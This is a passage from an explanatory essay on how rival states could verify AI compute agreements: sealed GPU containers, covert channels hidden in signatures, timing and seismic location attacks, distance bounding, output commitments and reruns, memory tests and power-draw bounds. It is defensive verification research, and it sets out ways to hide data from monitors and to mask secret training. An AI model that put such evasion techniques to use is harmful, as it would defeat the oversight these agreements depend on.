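where *g*, *p* and *q* are public and "mod" means the remainder after division. The number *r* becomes half of the signature. To hide ten bits, the device tries one *k* after another until ten agreed positions in *r* spell out the silo's number. This takes about 1,024 attempts on average, which an ordinary processor can finish in under a second. The finished signature is valid and looks as random as any other.

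A method in Simmons's 1985 paper hides much more. In a signature scheme invented by Taher Elgamal, the signature on a message *m* is a pair of numbers, *x* and *y*. Normally the device would start from a random number, but here it uses the hidden message *h* instead. It computes *x* = *w*<sup>*h*</sup> mod *p*, and then finds the *y* for which

*m* = *ux* + *hy* mod (*p* − 1),

where *w* and *p* are public and *u* is the private key. Anyone can check this signature with the public key. A receiver who also has *u* can solve the equation for *h*.

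Suppose *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 7, which are unrealistically small numbers. The device signs the message 9 and hides the number 3. It computes *x* = 5<sup>3</sup> mod 23 = 10, and then *y* = 9, because 7 × 10 + 3 × 9 = 97, which leaves the message, 9, as the remainder when divided by 22. The receiver then solves 9 = 70 + 9*h* mod 22, and the only solution is *h* = 3. At realistic sizes, Simmons says, the most popular signature schemes could conceal a couple of hundred bits.

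In the container scheme, B would need the monitoring device's private key to use the Elgamal method, and B should not have that key if the device creates it after the doors close. But the trial-and-error method works without the key. Even one hidden bit per answer would be enough to reveal the location, because 24 bits can identify any square kilometer in a country the size of China. At one liveness ping every five seconds, the device could send those bits in two minutes.

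*Nuclear Command and Control* remedies this with a signature scheme, such as RSA, that leaves the device no choice of signature. Each message has exactly one valid signature, provided the parties fix the message format and the device has built its key properly. A can use the public key to confirm that the device sent that signature before forwarding the message. Simmons notes that with a shared secret key instead, the party carrying the messages would have to trust the other side until it received the key.

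The scheme has to make a second valid signature for the same message impossible, because A cannot check that the device chooses *k* by a fixed rule. Some versions of DSA compute *k* from the message and the private key, but A would need the private key to check that the device followed that rule.

The attestation reports of current chips do not meet this standard because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA sign them with ECDSA, a relative of DSA that also starts from a random number. A should therefore keep these reports inside the container. The monitoring device could check the reports from all 144 GPUs and send B a single RSA-signed message saying whether they all passed. B would then have to trust the device to check them correctly.

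Commitments have the same weakness, because each one includes a random number. A device could try many random numbers until the hash contained the bits it was meant to hide. A can prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself. B can still rely on the commitments, because A still can't find two records with the same hash.

Harack and colleagues warn that a Prover could hide stolen data in the last digits of timestamps and other numbers, where the Verifier would expect noise. B's equipment could hide data from A in the same way, so every number that leaves the container should have no more digits than B needs.

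### What the response time gives away

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If B receives an answer 10 milliseconds after sending a challenge, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the device is within 1,000 kilometers. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. By measuring from several cities, B could draw a circle around each one and look for the container where the circles overlap.

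A could add a random delay to each answer, but this gives little protection if B can ask millions of times. B would keep only the fastest answers from each city, and some of those would have almost no added delay.

A fixed delay works better. A could send all the traffic through a gateway in its capital, at an address that B already knows. The gateway passes each challenge to the container and always releases the answer 250 milliseconds after the challenge arrived. As long as the container never takes longer than that, B measures only the distance to the gateway. B can't conclude from a slow answer that the device is far away, although a quick answer would prove that it is near. The fixed delay also prevents the monitoring device from hiding bits in the timing of its answers.

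A also has to hide the link between the gateway and the container. A radio transmitter next to the container could reveal its location, so A would probably use a cable. If B were spying on A's networks, it could send challenges in an irregular rhythm and look for a line carrying traffic in the same rhythm. A could send dummy messages to many other sites around the clock so that every line looked equally busy.

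### Earthquakes, bangs and pulses

A gateway can't disguise what the sensors record. Harack and colleagues describe an attack in which B triggers a "loud" event, such as an electromagnetic pulse or a minor earthquake, and checks exactly when it appears in the container's readings. A few events in different places would be enough to locate every container.

Suppose B sets off an underground explosion at noon. Seismic waves travel through rock at about 6 kilometers per second, so if the accelerometer records a tremor 50 seconds later, the container is about 300 kilometers from the explosion. If the timestamp is accurate to 0.1 seconds, B learns the distance to within about 0.6 kilometers. If A releases only one-minute averages, B learns it only to within about 360 kilometers.

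The same calculation gives very different results for other signals:

| Signal | Speed | Distance covered in 0.1 seconds | Distance covered in one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in air | 0.34 km/s | 34 meters | 20 km |
| Seismic wave | 6 km/s | 0.6 km | 360 km |
| Electromagnetic pulse | 300,000 km/s | 30,000 km | Far more than the size of the Earth |

An electromagnetic pulse is therefore useful to B only if the timestamps are very fine. A loud noise could reveal the container's location even in one-minute averages, but only if it were audible there. B might not need to cause an event, since seismologists publish the times and places of natural earthquakes. A local power cut could also help B if the container's power readings dipped at the same moment.

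Averaging hides the location less well if B can repeat the event. Suppose the averages cover each minute on the clock and B knows that the container is between 0 and 360 kilometers away. B times an explosion so that the wave reaches 180 kilometers exactly when one minute ends and the next begins. If the tremor appears in the first minute, the container is less than 180 kilometers away, and if it appears in the second, the container is farther away. Each explosion timed this way halves the remaining range, so ten could reduce it from 360 kilometers to about 350 meters. A would surely notice a rival setting off ten explosions, but natural earthquakes would slowly give B the same kind of information.

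### What A's protection costs B

Harack and colleagues suggest several defenses, and most of them make tampering harder for B to detect.

A could shield the container against sound, vibration and radio waves. This weakens B's monitoring relatively little if the sensors are on the inner wall, because a drill that gets through the shielding still has to touch the wall. But the space between the shielding and the wall would give A's engineers a quiet place to prepare.

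Sensors with lower accuracy and time resolution would weaken B's monitoring more. If A cut into the wall for two seconds, the cutting would make up only a thirtieth of a one-minute average, and the cooling system's normal vibration might hide it.

Another option is for A to disguise the timing of events inside the enclosure by delaying the readings by a secret amount that changes unpredictably. B could cancel a constant delay by using one extra event, just as a satellite navigation receiver corrects the error in its own clock by using one extra satellite. A should delay all the sensors' readings by the same amount at any given time, so that B can still tell whether a vibration and a drop in power happened together.

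The most promising defense is to let B see only the result of an analysis. Software that both states have approved would examine the raw readings and report whether anyone had tampered with the container. Harack and colleagues say that A should scrutinize this software extremely closely. For example, a program that raised an alarm whenever the vibration increased between 50 and 51 seconds after noon would look like a tamper detector but would measure the distance to B's explosion.

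If this software ran inside the container, the raw readings would never leave it, and B would receive one bit, as in the missile plan. But B could not search the readings for signs of an attack that nobody had foreseen when the states approved the software. The states could store the readings inside the container and examine them together at the next inspection, though by then A might have had months to use the chips.

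The alarm can reveal the location too. If a tremor is strong enough to make the monitoring device erase its key, the pings stop. B sends a ping every five seconds, so it knows when the tremor hit to within about five seconds. Seismic waves travel 30 kilometers in that time, so B can estimate the device's distance from the epicenter to within about 30 kilometers. The sensors therefore have to tolerate shocks that affect the whole container, but A might exploit this tolerance by using a real or simulated earthquake to cover the noise of a break-in.

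Harack and colleagues do not expect any of these defenses to be perfect, but they think that the defenses together might satisfy A well enough for a deal. That seems plausible if A only needs to prevent B from targeting the container precisely. Knowing its location only to within a few hundred kilometers would not help B much in planning a strike, particularly if A occasionally moved the container.

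### Fast answers or delayed ones

B has a reason to want fast answers even if it isn't trying to find the container, because a strict time limit would restrict how far away A could relay the challenges. But A needs to delay the answers to hide the container's location.

At fiber speed, a time limit of *T* milliseconds allows the device to be up to 100 × *T* kilometers away:

| Time limit for the answer | Greatest possible distance | What B can conclude |
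|---|---|---|
| 300 milliseconds | 30,000 km | The device could be anywhere on Earth |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | The device is in this part of the world |
| 0.1 milliseconds | 10 km | The device is in or near this town |
| 100 nanoseconds | 10 meters | The device is in or beside this container |

No two points on the Earth's surface are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so if A's gateway makes every answer take 300 milliseconds in total, B learns nothing from the timing about where the device is and cannot rule out any relay. With a 10-millisecond limit, B would learn the region but still could not rule out a relay to a machine in the next town. Ruling out nearly all relays would require an even shorter limit, which B could impose only from right beside the container.

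Even if A did not delay the answers for secrecy, B could not tell from their timing over an ordinary network whether the right machine was answering. One extra kilometer of fiber adds only 10 microseconds to the round trip, and network traffic causes much larger variations. B therefore loses less from the delay than it might seem.

### Measuring distance inside the container

The solution is for a trusted module in the container to test whether each chip is within a few meters of it, then sign a message that all 144 have passed. A's gateway could delay this message by any amount, because the time-sensitive part of the exchange would already be over. B would learn that the chips were near the module, but not where the module was.

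Cryptographers call such a test distance bounding. According to *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026), Stefan Brands and David Chaum introduced it in 1994 to protect against relay attacks. It now has uses in payment cards and car keys, where a thief might relay the signal from a key inside the owner's house. A well-known version by Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn would work like this in the container:

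1. The module and the chip share a secret key. They exchange fresh random numbers and use them with the key to compute the same two secret lists of bits.
2. The module starts its clock and sends a random bit. If the bit is 0, the chip returns the next bit from the first list. If it is 1, the chip returns the next bit from the second list.
3. The module stops its clock and checks the answer. The two sides repeat this many times.
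4. The module accepts the chip only if every answer is correct and arrives within the time limit.

If *d* is the greatest permitted distance, *c* the speed of light and *t* the time the chip takes to respond, the time limit for a reply is 2*d*/*c* + *t*. Light travels about 30 centimeters per nanosecond, so a signal takes about 40 nanoseconds to travel 6 meters and back.

A relay is too slow to meet this limit, but A could try to cheat by guessing each of the module's bits and asking the distant chip for its answers in advance. A would guess right half the time, and when it guessed wrong it would still have an even chance of returning the correct bit, so it would pass each round with probability 3/4. Its chance of passing all 64 rounds would be (3/4)<sup>64</sup>, or about one in 100 million.

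The processing time *t* has to be very short and predictable. If the module allows a microsecond for processing and A has hardware that answers instantly, the device could be 150 meters farther away than it appears. *Low-power Distance Bounding* (2014) lists a short processing time and a precise estimate of the distance as the two main conditions for such a protocol to work.

An ordinary attestation can't be used for the fast part of distance bounding. *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) explains that distance-bounding protocols tolerate errors of only several nanoseconds, and the time a chip needs to produce a signature varies too much for that. Current AI chips aren't built for this, and each would need special hardware, such as an ultra-wideband radio and a high-precision clock, securely wired to its root of trust.

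A prototype shows how much precision is lost without such hardware. *simTPM* (2019) used distance bounding between a security module on a phone's SIM card and the code that starts the phone, and considered a limit of 721 microseconds. Light could travel to a point 108 kilometers away and back in that time. A real relay would add delays, so the test might still catch many attacks, but the speed of light alone would not guarantee that the other device was inside the phone, or inside a container.

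Some methods detect relays without timing. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), two protected programs on the same processor can each compute a key that depends on that processor. One program encrypts B's challenge, and the other must decrypt it. If A relays the challenge to another machine, the keys differ and the decryption fails. The method needs no special clock, but it depends on the same processor protections that researchers have broken with cheap devices attached to the memory. An attacker who could read the key from protected memory could use it on any machine.

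*On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* points out that distance bounding establishes how far away a device is but does not always identify it. If A had copied a chip's key into a small device and hidden that device inside the container, the module would accept it as the chip. The test would therefore rule out relays to the outside but not a fake device inside, so the joint inspection and the tamper sensors would have to catch that.

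Most importantly, B would now have to trust the module. The same paper criticizes an earlier proposal to attach a trusted USB device to a machine so that a remote party can detect relays, because the device would have to stay intact in an untrusted environment. The module would have to do the same. If A could steal the module's signing key, A could report that all 144 chips were present while they were in another building. If A could move the module without triggering an alarm, A could set it up next to any machines whose keys A had.

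This is still an improvement for B, because one simple module is easier to protect than 144 complex AI chips. The two states could vet the module as they vet the container's other monitoring devices, and attach it to the enclosure so that removing it destroys its key. But A would have to accept a device with a precise clock and perhaps a radio, much like the hidden transmitter it fears. A wired connection between the module and the chips would be easier for A to accept. The inspectors would already have checked where the cables ran, and the timing would show that nobody had since extended them to another building.

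### The same clock in export control

Officials in Washington want to use response times for the opposite purpose, to find out where chips are. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by shipping chips through other countries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a chip could show its location by answering challenges from servers around the world. A chip in China could not answer a server in Singapore as quickly as a chip in Singapore could.

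The method does not need to be precise, since export control often requires knowing only which country a chip is in. Its main weakness is the private key. If a smuggler extracted the key and put it in a device in Singapore, the chip would appear to be there. According to the report, location verification would therefore probably require better protection against tampering.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company statements or location signals based on pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially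 infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is technically plausible, since measuring a response time is simple, but it does not show that the measurement would withstand a determined smuggler.

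The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes a Politico report that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signaled support for a group of chip bills for the first time. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that this was the last approval needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, to the annual defense bill. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so location pings may not become mandatory even if it passes.

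On November 30, NVIDIA announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for audits by the US government.

Such tracking could conflict with the container scheme. If a foreign military bought NVIDIA chips and the law required the chips to report their location, the United States could learn the location that the scheme was supposed to keep secret. A's gateway could delay the pings, but then the chips would fail the export check. The two states would need an exemption for sealed containers, perhaps with regular inspections instead of pings.

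They could also use less accurate location methods, which Harack and colleagues suggest might ease the conflict with military secrecy. A large country could show that its containers were somewhere on its territory and reveal very little. But if the country were the size of Singapore, B would have only a few hundred square kilometers to search.

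## What the data show about the computation

Premise 4 requires the streams to report accurately what the chips compute. A sealed container with safe keys could still run a forbidden model, because state A decides what to send into it. State B therefore needs evidence about the computation itself, while A wants to keep its models, queries and answers secret. Suppose the agreement forbids training in the container and allows inference only with models that both states have approved.

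### Software that both states have reviewed

B could rely on software to enforce this rule. The two states would review an inference program together and agree on its hash. The container's processors would load the program and attest to it. The program would run only approved models and count the tokens (word fragments) they produce. The monitoring device would then send B a signed summary.

B learns only that the approved program ran and how much it produced. Lawfare describes a demonstration by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which all parties could inspect the code before it ran on private data from several organizations. The participants were cooperating, so the demonstration did not test what happens when one of them tries to forge the evidence.

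Attested software works just as well at a secret location. But it is only as reliable as the attestation, which researchers have forged with cheap equipment. With the other methods, B relies less on what the processors report about themselves.

### Recording everything that crosses the wall

A secret computation is of little use to A if its results never leave the container. The data-center design by Cankaya and colleagues therefore concentrates on the cables. All traffic has to pass through a gateway device, which handles outgoing data as follows:

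1. It overwrites the parts of each packet's header that the sender could choose freely, such as port numbers, because A could hide messages there. Where the new values have to be random, A and B generate them together. Each side commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the device combines them.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
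3. It hashes the contents and sends only the hashes to B.
4. A glass splitter gives A a copy of the signal that B receives. A recomputes the hashes and confirms that nothing else has left.
5. A stores the original data in case B asks for them.

This design doesn't need a processor that both sides trust. The only parts both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, which they can inspect. They also have to be sure that no other connection exists, so the design relies on physical monitoring of the site.

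Nobody has yet tested the device in hardware, but a software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second. If each of the container's 144 chips produced 2,000 tokens per second, and each token travelled in 200 bytes of packaging, as Cankaya and colleagues assume for large clusters, the container would send about 460 megabits per second. That is about 12 times what the simulation handled, but far below the 100 gigabits per second that other researchers' devices for cleaning network traffic have reached. A would have to store about 5 terabytes a day, which is easily affordable.

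### Rerunning a random sample

B later picks a random sample of the hashes. A reveals the data behind them at a neutral facility, which runs the approved model on the same inputs and compares the outputs.

Suppose B checks each committed output with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and 5,000 outputs broke the rules. The chance of missing all of them is 0.999<sup>5,000</sup> ≈ 0.0067, or about 0.7 percent. If only 500 outputs broke the rules, the chance would be about 61 percent. Sampling is therefore likely to detect frequent cheating but can easily miss rare violations.

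The number of samples does not have to grow with the amount of computing. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1 percent of the records were false, 3,200 samples would be enough to detect false reports with 96 percent probability, however many records there were.

These figures apply only to outputs that the gateway recorded. If data leave through a hidden cable, the gateway records no hash for B to choose, and a secret training run inside the container may produce no outgoing data at all.

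The comparison also has to be exact or nearly exact. AI chips round their results as they add numbers, so the same calculation can give slightly different answers depending on the order of the additions. If the facility tolerates small differences, A can hide information in them.

Recent work has made exact reruns possible. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA chips on an ordinary processor, exactly in every test case. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) did the same for whole language models, using software that imitates several NVIDIA chips. The neutral facility would therefore not need the same chips as the container, although imitating them in software is slow and someone would have to extend the work to each new generation. The operator has to record details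 such as the chip model, the software versions and the number of queries processed together, and must avoid operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order.

Training is harder to rerun. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that small numerical differences accumulated over longer recomputed stretches. Shorter stretches reduce the error but require more frequent hashing, which slows training.

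The facility also has to run large models on hardware that at least one side distrusts. Cankaya suggests a solution in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A simple, trusted device sends the inputs to a fast but untrusted AI chip and withholds the output that A claimed. The chip returns its result, and the trusted device compares it with A's claim. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never receives the claimed output.

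Sampled reruns don't require revealing the hardware's location, because they take place elsewhere. But B has to know that the hashes cover everything that left the container, and it has no inspectors at the hidden site to check the cables.

### How much can leave without an explanation

Even a complete record might contain hidden messages. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, proposes measuring how much information they could carry. All traffic passes through a device that B controls, and the device commits to the encrypted data. B regularly picks an output at random, and A has to show that an approved computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it.

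If the approved model could have produced only one token at a certain point, that token can't carry a hidden message. If it could equally well have produced either of two tokens, A can choose between them and hide one bit. The better the approved computation predicts the outputs, the less secret information they can contain.

The paper describes three confidential ways to rerun the computation. A could rerun it inside an enclosure that B controls, B could rerun it inside an enclosure that A controls, or A could supply a zero-knowledge proof. The paper outlines a plan for a prototype but has no test results for the whole system.

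Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) tested the rerun itself in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. On a model with 30 billion parameters, their check limited the data an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5 percent of the theoretical maximum. That maximum is about 17 bits per token, so Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could still get out. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, this would add up to 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a 1-terabyte model in less than three days.

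A container is much smaller, and at the same rate its 144 chips could leak 144 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 28,800 bits per second. Leaking the same model would take almost nine years, but leaking ten kilobytes of text, or several pages, would take about three seconds. The limit would prevent A from removing a large model it had secretly trained, but not from using that model inside the container and extracting short answers. Exact reruns could close most of this gap.

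Neither design limits what A sends into the container. A could send in training data disguised as ordinary queries, secretly train a model, and leave it in the container's memory until A had a use for it.

### Filling the chips' memory

B could look for such a model by testing how much free memory the chips have. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, developed a test that does not rely on attestation or on the chip's own usage counters:

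1. The Verifier fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data, which nobody can compress.
2. At an unpredictable moment, it sends fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU has to compute a hash that depends on those numbers and on the stored data, reading the data in an order it can't predict.
4. The Verifier checks the answer and how long it took.

If A has moved the random data elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch the data over a slower connection. In a test with an H100 and 60 gigabytes of random data, the answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data were in the computer's main memory. Running a model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU pushed some of the random data out and caused a clearly visible delay.

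Monfared and colleagues also tested three kinds of timed puzzles, which take longer to solve when a model is using the same GPU. The puzzles raised power consumption, and those that ran continuously slowed the legitimate work. The memory test hardly slowed that work, but it took up most of the GPU's memory by design. The researchers set no formal thresholds and did not measure error rates. They say the measurements indicate use but do not prove it.

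A 350-millisecond gap is large enough to detect despite the fixed delay A uses to hide the location. If A's gateway released every answer 250 milliseconds after an honest chip would have finished, an answer from slower memory would still arrive late. But A could forward the challenge to another GPU of the same model outside the container. Monfared and colleagues accept this possibility, but B can't, so a trusted module inside the container would have to send the challenges and measure the response times.

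Such a module could also erase secret models. Cankaya's overview describes filling all of a machine's memory and disks with random data, then testing random samples to confirm that nothing else is left. This would take tens of minutes for the memory in a group of servers and hours for the disks. A secret training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need about 70 days on 144 chips. If the module erased the whole container once a week, the run would lose its progress each time unless A could get the partly trained model out first. The limit on unexplained output would make that very slow.

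This combination is promising in theory, but the experiments on erasing memory are at an early stage. Disks may have spare capacity that the random data never reach. A would also lose the use of the container for several hours each week, at times that might be inconvenient for a military.

### Guards in place of keys

Cankaya's overview sets out a complete system for monitoring AI hardware between rival states that both have excellent hackers. The system combines network taps, commitments, random samples and exact reruns. It may use signing keys and seals but does not rely on them alone. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon find a way to detect all tampering by a highly capable state without guarding the hardware, and thinks it may never happen.

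The system therefore requires a site that B's inspectors can visit. Cameras, sensors or guards monitor who enters, which devices they touch and where the cables run. Inspectors randomly select optical parts to examine more closely. The records never leave the site, even in encrypted form. Three small computer clusters at the site rerun samples of the computation: one that A trusts, one that B trusts and one from a third party. All three receive the same data, and a result leaves the site only if all three produce it.

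| | Sealed container | Cankaya's system |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against tampering | Walls, sensors and keys | Guards, cameras and inspections |
| How B knows that a hash is genuine | A signature | A cable from a known device, under watch |
| Where samples are rerun | A neutral facility | The monitored site |
| What B knows about the location | Nothing precise | The address |

The two proposals show why trusting keys less requires more physical access. With a key, B can identify which device sent a message without seeing the device. If B's inspectors can follow a cable from the tap to their own receiver, they can identify the sender without a key. Once the inspectors leave, the signature is again the only link between the message and the device.

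MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* makes a similar point about enclosures and jamming equipment. Physics limits how much information can get past them, but someone has to monitor and inspect the equipment.

Cankaya argues that catching cheaters is easier than ordinary computer security, because a state that wants to keep its cheating secret fails if B catches it even once. This argument also applies to the container, but it is weaker there because everyone around the container at the hidden site works for A. In a guarded building, A would have to get past people as well as machines.

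### A sealed network module

A network tap inside the container could recover some of the benefits of the low-trust design. The two states would install a gateway like the one Cankaya and colleagues propose and seal it into the container, with every data cable routed through it.

B would then depend much less on the GPUs. If the GPUs' attestation keys leaked, A could not use them to change the record of what entered and left. The two states could vet the module the same way as the container's other monitoring devices.

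But the module's hashes would still have to travel to B through A's network. B could not watch the cable, so the module would have to sign its hashes and number them so that B could tell if any were missing. The record would then depend on one key instead of hundreds. That key would be extremely valuable to A, so the module would need the best tamper protection in the container.

Even with a stolen key, A could not sign whatever it liked, because the committed outputs must still match a rerun. A would need to produce genuine outputs from an approved model somewhere else, which would take a lot of computing if it had declared a busy container but very little if it had declared a nearly idle one.

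A could also try to communicate with the chips without using the data cables. For example, a secret program could vary its power consumption, and A's engineers could read the pattern from the power cable outside. According to Cankaya's overview, radio signals and power lines are the most important of these hidden channels, and reducing them to less than a few kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating them. Metal walls and power filters would help, and A has its own reason to want them because they also make the container harder to find.

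The module cannot replace the guards, because it would not record traffic on a new cable that A ran through the wall. Only the tamper sensors could reveal such a cable. With the module, premise 4 therefore depends less on the AI chips but more on premise 3, that nobody has altered the enclosure.

### Would a military accept commitments?

Harack and colleagues have good reason to doubt that a military would commit to every byte. B could tell from the number of hashes alone how busy the container is, and might take a sudden increase as a sign of an operation. A could hide this by sending filler traffic so that B always received the same number of hashes per minute.

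A greater problem is that each commitment also obliges A to produce the data if B selects them. A's queries might contain war plans or the name of the base where the container is hidden. A would have to copy these records at the secret site and take them to a facility containing B's equipment. In Cankaya's overview, the records would stay on A's premises, but B's computers would still process them in readable form. The overview warns that leaking even a few bits could be serious, and that a malicious device could leak one bit with each fault it deliberately caused.

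The states could reduce the risk by limiting what they check. Confirming that an approved model produced an output requires a rerun, but nobody has to judge what the output was for. Enforcing a rule against certain uses would be much more intrusive, because a program would have to interpret the text. A might also insist on waiting a year before any record is opened, by which time most military plans would be out of date, but B would then learn of a violation a year late.

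Zero-knowledge proofs would let A keep the records to itself. Cankaya's overview cites a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, one GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day. If all succeeded, B could be 95 percent confident that no more than 2.7 percent of that day's outputs broke the rules.

This method suits a secret location better than any other kind of rerun, because A can produce the proofs wherever it likes. But proofs take longer for larger models, and most proof systems require A to publish the model's structure. They also calculate with whole numbers, so they don't exactly reproduce the rounding of AI chips. An exact proof would have to reproduce that rounding, which remains an unsolved problem. Like any rerun, a proof covers only the outputs that the module recorded.

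### What total power use can still show

If A refuses detailed commitments, B might at least receive the container's total energy use. Every calculation uses energy, and a separate meter inside the enclosure can measure it without relying on the chips. A could report one total per day, which would reveal very little about the location.

However, the energy needed for one operation varies. It depends on the number format and even on the values the chip is multiplying. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work A could disguise in this way. If A declares *D* operations, the energy budget allows it to hide at most

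*H* = [(*e*<sub>max</sub> − *e*<sub>min</sub>) × *D* + *O*] / *e*<sub>hidden</sub>

operations. Here *e*<sub>max</sub> and *e*<sub>min</sub> are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, *e*<sub>hidden</sub> is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and *O* is the uncertainty about the energy that the chip uses for everything else.

On NVIDIA A100 chips, a declared operation in a common number format needed between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and a hidden one in a lower-energy format needed as little as 0.51. Each declared operation could therefore mask about two hidden ones. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, the meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the lower-energy format also runs faster.

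That limit is theoretical, but Kimpson and colleagues also carried out the attack. An honest run processed data that needed a lot of energy. A cheating run performed the same declared operations on data that needed less, and used the energy saved for hidden work equal to as much as 41 percent of the machine's capacity. Both runs used the same total energy. If the result applied to the whole container, A could hide the work of about 59 of its 144 chips. Nobody has yet extended the calculation to many chips that share power and cooling.

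B could reduce the limit to 5.9 percent by rerunning the declared work, but only if B knew the chips' clock speed and assumed that the hidden work resembled the language-model calculations in the experiment. No method for reliably observing the clock speed is ready yet, and without knowing that speed, a rerun leaves the limit at about 100 percent.

The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. Baker and colleagues warn that a Prover could inflate its declarations, for example by claiming to have run a workload more times than it did. They think this is hardest to detect when the code contains useless calculations that the Prover skips.

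Cankaya expects energy totals to be too coarse to detect secret AI development. That seems right for a busy container, but the totals are more useful when the container is idle. If A declares no work, *D* is zero and only the uncertainty *O* remains. With the A100 measurements, the formula then gives an upper limit on hidden work of 26 percent of capacity, or about 5 percent if each hidden operation needs as much energy as in the language-model experiment. Power readings taken many times a second might also reveal the regular rhythm of training, but they could expose A's data or the container's location.

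A military that refused commitments might still agree to report daily energy totals for containers it kept in reserve. B could then be fairly confident that the containers were not doing much training. Once A started using them, B could learn very little from the same totals about what the containers were computing.

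## Undeclared hardware and the doubt that remains

Sensors, commitments and power meters give state B evidence only about the chips inside the containers. The containers would send the same messages whether or not state A had other chips elsewhere. B therefore needs separate evidence for premise 6, that the Prover has accounted for its hardware outside the enclosure.

Suppose A has 200 containers with one rack of 72 chips each, or 14,400 chips in all. Suppose also that B estimates A's national total at one million chips and could be wrong by 5 percent. That error would be 50,000 chips, about three and a half times the number in the containers. At Gloria Z's estimated rate, 50,000 chips could reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about five hours if A could link them efficiently.

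Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a Prover who wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to be detected. If the containers are well monitored, that method is probably using undeclared chips.

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers, which are hard to detect. Advances in distributed training also allow many small sites (the report's example is 5,000 chips each) to work on one model. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow enough to monitor. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines for the most advanced chips.

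Inspectors would record each chip at the factory and enter its owner and location in a registry. Baker and colleagues suggest checking random samples until the chips are destroyed, using cameras and identifiers that are hard to fake. Owners of small numbers of chips could be exempt.

If this worked, A could not add new chips to a hidden stock, and the old ones would gradually fail. If 5 percent failed each year, 50,000 hidden chips would shrink to about 39,000 in five years. But better algorithms might let A do more with the remaining chips than it could once do with all 50,000.

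Chips sold before the agreement are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organization Epoch AI that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. These figures appear to be in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power in which a chip faster than an H100 counts as more than one. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the remaining 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are, and Epoch's catalog of large data centers covers only 15 percent of the total.

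Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it tracks who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction to the data, which had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The double counting had inflated the "Other" category, which would include any hidden chips, by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent of the world total. An error of 5 percent is therefore realistic for public data, though two governments with access to the manufacturers' records should do better.

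Estimates for a single country can be much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply, including computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, about 200 times the number of chips in the example fleet. In a companion analysis based on demand, ChinaTalk found that surveillance, military-related work and recommendation systems were among the hardest uses to estimate.

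### What smuggling shows about tracking

The record of American export controls on AI chips since 2022 gives some idea of how well outsiders can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

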